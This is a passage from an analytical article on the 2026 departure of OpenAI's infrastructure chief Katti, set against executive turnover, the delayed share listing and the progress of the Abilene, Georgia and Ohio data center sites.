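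Other outlets reported higher numbers by including less senior people. A Chinese report, 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), counted at least 11 exits between April and mid-July. Business Insider counted 13 for the year by August 21, and TechRadar counted Malone as the fourteenth. On that count, Katti is at least the fifteenth.

It's hard to know whether thirteen exits in the first 233 days of the year is a lot, because none of these counts includes the total number of posts at that rank. The pace is about 20 exits a year, which would be an alarming 40 percent of OpenAI's senior people if it has 50 such posts, but an unremarkable 10 percent if it has 200.

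The best available baseline is 2025, when at least 12 senior executives left, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The 2026 pace was about 70 percent higher, but that probably overstates the change, because the two figures come from different outlets that define seniority differently and a growing company has more executives to lose. Turnover was also high elsewhere in AI. Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind the same week Lightcap announced his exit.

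The counts also leave out arrivals. OpenAI lost Dresser but gained Rajic, and several of its infrastructure leaders, including Katti himself, came from other large technology companies. Counting only exits would make any company that hires and loses many people look as if it were not replacing them.

Even a perfect count of executive departures couldn't show why any one person left. It would make a common cause more likely, but someone would still have to identify the cause and show that it applied to Katti.

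### The planned listing

OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited on December 2 in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. OpenAI took the first formal step on June 8 by confidentially sending American regulators a draft of the document that companies must file before selling shares to the public. A confidential filing lets a company answer regulators' questions before investors see its accounts.

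The listing date moved several times after that. About two weeks after the filing, advisers gave Altman a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to seek $1 trillion. Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Altman told them going below $1 trillion was a nonstarter. In August Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. On September 11 Altman ruled out 2026 on safety grounds, telling Fortune it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

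By December, 2026 was already out of the question, although headlines that month called the new date a delay. The new information was that OpenAI had a narrower range of dates in mind.

OpenAI's finances were less encouraging. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors wanted less than that, and by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. About $11 billion of that had arrived by early November. The lower valuation is still well above the $1 trillion that Altman had insisted on in June. But OpenAI reportedly lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, while its rival Anthropic, which listed on November 19, lost $567 million. OpenAI could also spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. At that rate, the $10 billion cut from its funding target would have lasted less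 than three months.

This could matter to an infrastructure chief, whose job is much easier when investors provide money readily. Katti gave notice about a month after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, which meant a longer wait for anyone planning to stay until the company went public. But no report says he was waiting for the listing, and departing executives usually keep the shares they have already earned.

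### Altman, Friar and the cost of compute

The dispute over spending is the part of the exodus story most closely related to Katti's own work. The tension between Altman and Friar that OODA Loop described wasn't new. According to ICTbusiness' *Orange Cyberdefense Establishes Cybersecurity Alliance with Mistral AI*, The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Friar was working with other executives to tighten spending while the board examined the company's computing deals more closely. Altman and Friar replied in a joint statement that the claims were "ridiculous" and that their plan for buying compute was on track.

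They also seem to have differed over the listing. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* says Friar reportedly doubted whether OpenAI could meet public-company reporting standards and whether its revenue was growing strongly enough. Citing Reuters, the article also says OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users.

These doubts are consistent with the argument about compute. When a company signs contracts years before it has the revenue to pay for them, a finance chief who sees revenue fall short will want fewer contracts, while a chief executive who thinks a lack of compute is limiting revenue will want more.

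By July, 智东西 was reporting that Friar had lost influence over major financial decisions and that colleagues had excluded her from some important meetings. If so, the setback was brief or limited, since she took over some of Simo's duties that summer and Estrada expects her to play a leading part in the listing. Each of them seems to have got something they wanted. The listing moved to 2027, the year Friar had reportedly favored, but the spending forecast went up.

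None of the reports names Katti as a party to the dispute, though he could have been caught between a boss asking for more capacity and a colleague asking what it would cost. OpenAI signed its largest lease two months before he gave notice, which would be odd if he had been losing the argument over spending. The lease's payment terms are also the kind a cautious finance chief would want.

### Research on turnover around a listing

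Managers often change as a company nears a stock market listing. *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) compares the early business plans of 50 venture-backed companies with documents from their listings and annual reports from about three years later. The companies rarely changed their line of business, but they often changed the people in charge. Roughly seven in ten of the original chief executives still had the job at the listing, and fewer than half did by the later report. Turnover was higher among the other top executives.

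*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to list but withdrew and stayed private, using a sample of about 1,800 American companies that filed between 1985 and 2003. Because struggling companies are more likely to withdraw, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each filing to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with how good its inventors are. Going public made inventors nearly a fifth more likely to leave, and the quality of the companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 percent. The listed companies also attracted new inventors.

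The first study applies to OpenAI better than the second because it covers executives below the top job and the years before a listing. It suggests that a fair amount of turnover is normal at this stage. But its companies were mostly small when the study began, and many probably replaced founders with experienced managers, whereas the people leaving OpenAI were already experienced managers.

Bernstein's result is about inventors at companies that had already listed. They may leave because a listing lets them sell their shares, which OpenAI's staff can already do to some extent. Two former employees told Forlini that many people made about $10 million each in a recent buyout of employee shares arranged by the company. So part of the effect of a listing may have come early at OpenAI. Neither study included anyone with a job like Katti's, and neither can explain an individual resignation.

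### Which explanations fit Katti

Some of the turnover was deliberate. One of Axios' sources called the August departures a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. The Next Web points out that a company about to go public needs the kind of executives Wall Street expects, and needs them in place early enough to sign the necessary documents. Rajic, who had been president and chief operating officer at Wiz, fits that description.

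The change from Katti to Ruddarraju doesn't fit it nearly as well. Of the two, only Katti had been a senior executive at a large public company. No source has said that Katti underperformed, and OpenAI would have been unwise to keep an underperformer as an adviser on its largest contracts.

A narrower version of this explanation is more plausible. OpenAI seems to have been giving fewer people broader jobs, which puts an executive who shares an area with a colleague at some risk. Brockman took over most of Simo's work, one executive got both research and safety, and Ruddarraju got all of compute. But OpenAI also divided Malone's job among three people, so it didn't do this consistently.

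Vesting, through which employees earn their shares over time, probably explains Lightcap's exit better than Katti's. Under a common American arrangement, shares vest over four years, with none vesting during the first. Katti joined in late November 2025 and planned to leave on November 15, 2026, so under those terms he would have left a week or two before any of his shares vested. His terms aren't public. They may have had no waiting period, or his work as an adviser may count toward it. Either way, he had much less time to build up shares than Lightcap, who had been there for eight years.

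*Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026) describes competition for data center specialists as a problem even for companies that offer very large pay packages. Meta had already hired several of Katti's former colleagues, and OpenAI itself hired Katti from Intel. But no report has linked him to Meta or any other rival, and a job at one would be very hard to combine with advising OpenAI on its data centers.

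The remaining explanation, the appeal of founding a company, has the most evidence behind it. Katti had founded two companies before, and investors were offering former OpenAI executives unusually good terms. Sunil (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* that, four months after announcing his exit, Weil was trying to raise at least $150 million for a new science company at a valuation of at least $750 million. If that valuation includes the new money, $150 million would buy investors 20 percent of the company, and Weil, any co-founders and the staff would keep the rest.

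Someone who had just spent a year arranging chips, power and financing for OpenAI could probably expect a similar welcome. This explanation also fits a milder exodus, in which executives leave because their time at OpenAI has made it so easy to raise money elsewhere. Unhappiness at OpenAI may have made the offers more tempting, but there is no public evidence that Katti was unhappy there.

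## Whether changes of leadership have slowed the data centers

If Katti left at the end of a successful year and Ruddarraju was ready to take over, OpenAI's sites should stay on schedule and its partners should hardly notice the change. If his exit was part of an exodus, more people should follow him, dates should slip, and partners may try to reopen their deals. If strategy reshaped his job, OpenAI would drop sites or swap them for others, as it did in March when it gave up the Abilene expansion. Lockwood reports in *AI datacenters* that Microsoft has since leased that part of the site, which has 700 MW of capacity.

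By early December 2026, two of OpenAI's three best-known sites had had some kind of delay. The delay at Abilene, Texas, began before the April exits. The Georgia delay came after Chris Malone, the data center chief, left in August, but local officials blamed at least part of it on noise.

### How losing an executive could delay a site

Grid connections best illustrate The Next Web's argument that ties to utilities, planners and builders belong to individuals. A company that wants several hundred megawatts applies to the local utility, which has to work out what new lines and substations to build. This can take years, and the customer's plans usually change in the meantime. Utilities are wary because developers often ask for power in several places and build in only one. The utility's engineers may start design work early if they trust the person they're dealing with, while a newcomer may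 have to wait for the paperwork. The Next Web points out that a site that can't get power on schedule strands money the company has already committed.

This work continues after a contract is signed. OpenAI has agreed to let Georgia Power, the state's main utility, cut the company's supply by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is under stress. Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reports that no Georgia Power customer had agreed to this before. Engineers on both sides will have to decide how quickly the power can drop and which servers to shut off first, and the people who negotiated the agreement probably know best what each side can accept.

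The counterargument is that these contracts bind OpenAI no matter who runs its compute organization, and that other companies do most of the building. In August, Friar listed data center development and energy delivery among the strengths of partners such as Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank. The partners' staff deal with most of the builders, utilities and officials.

Contracts leave some important decisions open, though. According to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SB Energy's leases in Ohio give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to construction milestones. If a building is late, OpenAI has to decide whether to wait, demand compensation or leave, and an executive who knows the landlord well will probably make a better decision than one who doesn't.

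The two arguments apply to different sites. OpenAI is only a customer at Abilene and a tenant in Ohio, so its own executives should matter least at those sites. In Georgia it deals directly with the utility and the county, so losing people should do the most harm there.

### Abilene

Abilene is the easiest site to check because it is nearly finished. Each of Crusoe's eight buildings there has about 103 MW of server power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the buildings with satellite images, state filings and company statements.

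| Date | Buildings working | Server power | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State filing and satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from earlier progress |

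The first two buildings opened about when state filings had said they would. The fourth did not. A filing had it due by March 24, 2026, and from above it looked finished by then, but on April 22 Oracle said that only 200 MW was operational at Abilene. Epoch AI therefore allows another month for the third and fourth buildings, which makes the fourth at least two months late. (An earlier estimate had all four working in April.)

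Peter Hoeschele and two other Stargate leaders left in April, when the building was already overdue. Keith Heyde, who had overseen Stargate's physical construction, had left by mid-March, so the timing of his exit fits the delay slightly better. But the building had about 80 percent of its chillers by mid-January, and Crusoe and Oracle were mainly responsible for finishing it.

The whole site also seems to have finished later than outsiders expected. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW in July 2026, counting cooling and other equipment as well as servers. Total power is typically about 1.3 times server power, so:

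7 buildings × 103 MW × 1.3 ≈ 937 MW

8 buildings × 103 MW × 1.3 ≈ 1,071 MW

The forecast therefore required all eight buildings to be operating by July. If the last two started in early November, the site was about four months late. The November date is uncertain because Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take as long as Building 3 to get from a similar stage to operation, which it put at seven months. Epoch AI's timeline now shows Building 3 starting in late May, which lengthens that period to eight months and moves Building 8's start to late November. In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

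This is hard to blame on the people who left. The July date was an outside forecast, not a promise by OpenAI or Oracle, and work sped up after the April exits. No new building opened between late December and late May, and then four opened in under four months. The faster pace mostly shows that Crusoe and Oracle could carry on without the people who left. It doesn't show that the exits were harmless, because crews had started all four buildings long before April.

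### Georgia

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* announced Project Camellia, a data center project due to receive 3.2 GW of power in phases between 2028 and 2032. The first approvals came quickly. The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026) reports that, hours after the announcement, the county submitted a form for the state's review of large developments, with the spaces for water use, energy supply and environmental effects still blank. Five weeks later, on August 26, the regional commission finished its report and the state's utility regulator approved the power contract.

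Approval of the preliminary site plan took much longer. The county manager expected commissioners to review the plan on September 14. They were due to vote on November 3 but postponed the vote for another two weeks because Commissioner Roger Burdette wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety (Effingham Herald, *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan*, 2026). They approved the plan unanimously on November 17, two days after Katti's last day at OpenAI (Effingham Herald, *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium*, 2026).

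This nine-week delay is the strongest support for the view that turnover does harm. It happened at the site where OpenAI does most of the work itself, after its data center chief had left, and the final objections were about design. The cause of the first seven weeks of delay isn't clear, so Malone's absence could have contributed.

But OpenAI could still answer the county's objections without him. Van Brimmer (2026) reports in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* that the company extended a 20-foot earth bank, added plants to a belt meant to dampen the sound, and changed the layout from four buildings to six without adding floor space.

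Much of the local anger also predates the exits of Malone and Katti. Officials had kept the project secret for months before July, and protesters were already outside OpenAI's open house that month. OpenAI evidently got on well with the county's leaders, and residents commonly complain that the two sides settled too much in private. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said when the project was announced that companies would get approvals only by "doing right by these communities" (Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026)). If he is right, noise barriers and tax payments probably matter more than who runs compute.

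Opponents had filed three lawsuits by mid-November. Residents and environmental advocates challenged the county's handling of the project over public input, environmental effects and electricity costs (Krugman, *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*, 2026). In October, plaintiffs asked a judge to void the land deal without a trial, alleging that the county's development authority broke laws on open meetings and public records (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). The newest suit alleges conspiracy and racketeering.

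The land case is probably the biggest threat to the schedule. OpenAI paid $773.6 million for land in the county, according to an Effingham Herald headline. The purchase suggests that OpenAI owns the land under Project Camellia, whoever finances the buildings.

Senator Raphael Warnock also visited the area and called for a moratorium on data centers (Senator Warnock's office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*). The county has put off until January a decision on its own proposed moratorium, which would cover only future projects.

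None of this has yet changed the dates for power. Crews are preparing the site, and OpenAI plans to start construction in early 2027, after a more detailed county review. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. At that speed, a building started as late as August 2027 could open in 2028. Georgia's buildings will probably take longer, because each would use about 530 MW if six shared the 3.2 GW, roughly four times as much as one at Abilene. Georgia Power also has to build substations and transmission lines. Still, OpenAI seems to have enough time to absorb a nine-week delay.

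### Ohio

Construction is least advanced at the Ohio campus, which is normal for its age. When OpenAI joined in August, the partners planned about six years of construction (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). In November, SB Energy's filing for its stock market listing still had the same dates, with 8,024 MW leased to OpenAI in phases from 2028 to 2032. Cape Fear Advisors reports that satellite images from October 27 to November 10 show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

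A term sheet from Pike County (2026) allows for up to 17 buildings, averaging about 470 MW each, so two would be enough for the first 800 MW, due in 2028. The county expected construction to begin in 2026, and it has begun only if clearing land counts as construction.

The term sheet, dated November 18, proposes $1.5 billion in payments in place of property taxes, including $120 million due even if no building ever operates. The county was still asking residents for comments because it had no final agreement with SB Energy. County officials seem to be seeking written protection rather than relying on personal assurances.

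Power supply is the larger worry. SB Energy describes the 9.2 GW of planned gas plants in its filing as "not yet financed or constructed", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Hearings on the first, a 1.77 GW plant, were scheduled for December 10 and January 6. In mid-November, a 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. AEP's new transmission line was further along, with a settlement filed on November 3, though its conditions include a study by PJM, the regional grid operator.

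In November SoftBank also took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment. SB Energy still says it has access to turbines that meet its timelines. If those turbines come late, the delay will have come from SoftBank's supply chain, where Katti's contacts would have been of limited use.

Portsmouth Gas DevCo is seeking approval for the gas plants, AEP is building the line and SB Energy is negotiating with the county. OpenAI isn't the applicant for any of this. Federal support also continued after Katti's announcement. The next day, an assistant energy secretary was in Cincinnati promoting the project, as Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

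SB Energy filed publicly for its listing on September 1 (BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026)), but by October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, later than expected, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Nvidia has already paid $1.5 billion for shares and agreed to buy another $1.5 billion at the listing price, but the second agreement lapses if the purchase hasn't closed by May 15, 2027. Losing that money would make the campus harder to finance, but there is no sign that the wait is related to OpenAI's staff changes.

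| Site | Early schedule | Latest known state | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | All eight buildings by about July 2026, on Epoch AI's forecast | Six delivered, last two probably working | About four months |
| Georgia | Site plan review on September 14, first power in 2028 | Site plan approved November 17, construction due in early 2027 | Nine weeks for the site plan, none for power |
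| Ohio | First buildings in 2028, last in 2032 | Some land cleared, no foundations by November 10 | None for the buildings |

### What followed the exits of April and August

Hoeschele, OpenAI's head of commercial partnerships, left in April, but OpenAI still announced its two largest sites that summer, the Georgia project in July and the Ohio lease in August. Talks on both may well have begun while Hoeschele was there, and Katti stayed to finish them. The April exits suggest that OpenAI can lose a senior dealmaker and keep signing deals as long as someone above that person remains, as Katti did until October.

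Energy prices reportedly helped to cause the pause of Stargate UK, which became public in the same month, and even an executive with good British contacts could hardly have lowered those prices.

After Malone left in August, The Next Web proposed watching for delays at Abilene, Georgia or Ohio as a test of his departure's effect. Just over three months later, the only known delay that began after he left is to Georgia's site plan. Colleagues had taken over his duties, which should have limited any damage.

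There is no sign so far that partners have reopened their terms. SB Energy amended its listing filing on November 19, four days after Katti's last day. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the amendment added third-quarter figures and changed one footnote, about the gas plants. A landlord would probably have to disclose a major change to its largest lease, though it doesn't have to tell investors that it is unhappy about a tenant's new executive.

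### Why it is too early to judge Katti's exit

Katti had been gone for less than three weeks by early December, and in that time crews were carrying out designs and orders that he or his predecessors had approved months before. If a utility engineer now takes longer to return OpenAI's calls, the result might be a substation that opens three months late in 2028. Katti is also still supposed to be advising the company, so any loss of his contacts should come later. Cape Fear Advisors' latest images of the Ohio site are from before he left, and Epoch AI's latest image of Abilene is from July, so neither could show a slowdown since his departure.

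Even a clear delay wouldn't prove that leadership changes had slowed a data center, because large sites are often late for other reasons. One example is Stargate Frontier, which Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way* that the site's gas plant got a permit for 2,582 MW on November 19. Texas had just ended a two-month pause in approving such plants for data centers. The pause affected other companies too, but it fell between Malone's exit and Katti's last day, so someone who knew only the dates might have blamed the turnover at OpenAI.

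When delays are common anyway, one late site is only weak evidence that changes of leadership have slowed the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of sites slip when changes of leadership do no harm, and 75 percent slip when they do. Someone who thought harm and no harm equally likely, and then saw one site slip, should raise the chance of harm only from 50 to 56 percent.

Delays can also cause departures, because a late building makes an infrastructure executive's job less pleasant. The fourth building at Abilene was late before the April departures. A shortage of money, or some other problem, could also both delay construction and drive people away. In its April survey of the Stargate sites, Epoch AI named financing, equipment and political opposition as the main risks, and all three can also make an executive want to leave.

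### Evidence that could show an effect

Comparing delays across sites would be better evidence than a delay at one site. If OpenAI's own relationships matter, the Georgia project should fall further behind schedule than those in Abilene and Ohio, where partners do most of the work, and further behind than the projects of other large Georgia Power customers. If the utility is late for everyone, a change at OpenAI is a poor explanation. Unusually strong local opposition in Georgia could also cause delays, so the comparison needs to separate delays in things residents can block, such as permits, from delays in ordinary engineering decisions.

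OpenAI's listing prospectus should reveal more. The Next Web expects it to describe the company's compute commitments and its reliance on key people. American rules require OpenAI to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before its formal presentations to investors. The company plans to list in the first half of 2027, so the prospectus could be published within months.

The warning about key people will probably be less useful than the contracts, because nearly every company says it depends on its senior managers. It would mean more if OpenAI named Ruddarraju alongside Altman, or said that it had lost people whose relationships it needed. Contracts are harder to keep vague. Companies often have to attach their most important ones, though they can black out sensitive terms. An amendment from after October 2026 could show that delivery dates had been pushed back or that OpenAI's rights had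 changed, and its wording might show why.

The most direct evidence that changes of leadership had slowed the data centers would be a partner telling investors that it was waiting for OpenAI to approve a design or settle a dispute. Oracle reported its progress at Abilene on its September earnings call, and SB Energy will have to keep its prospectus up to date until it sells its shares.
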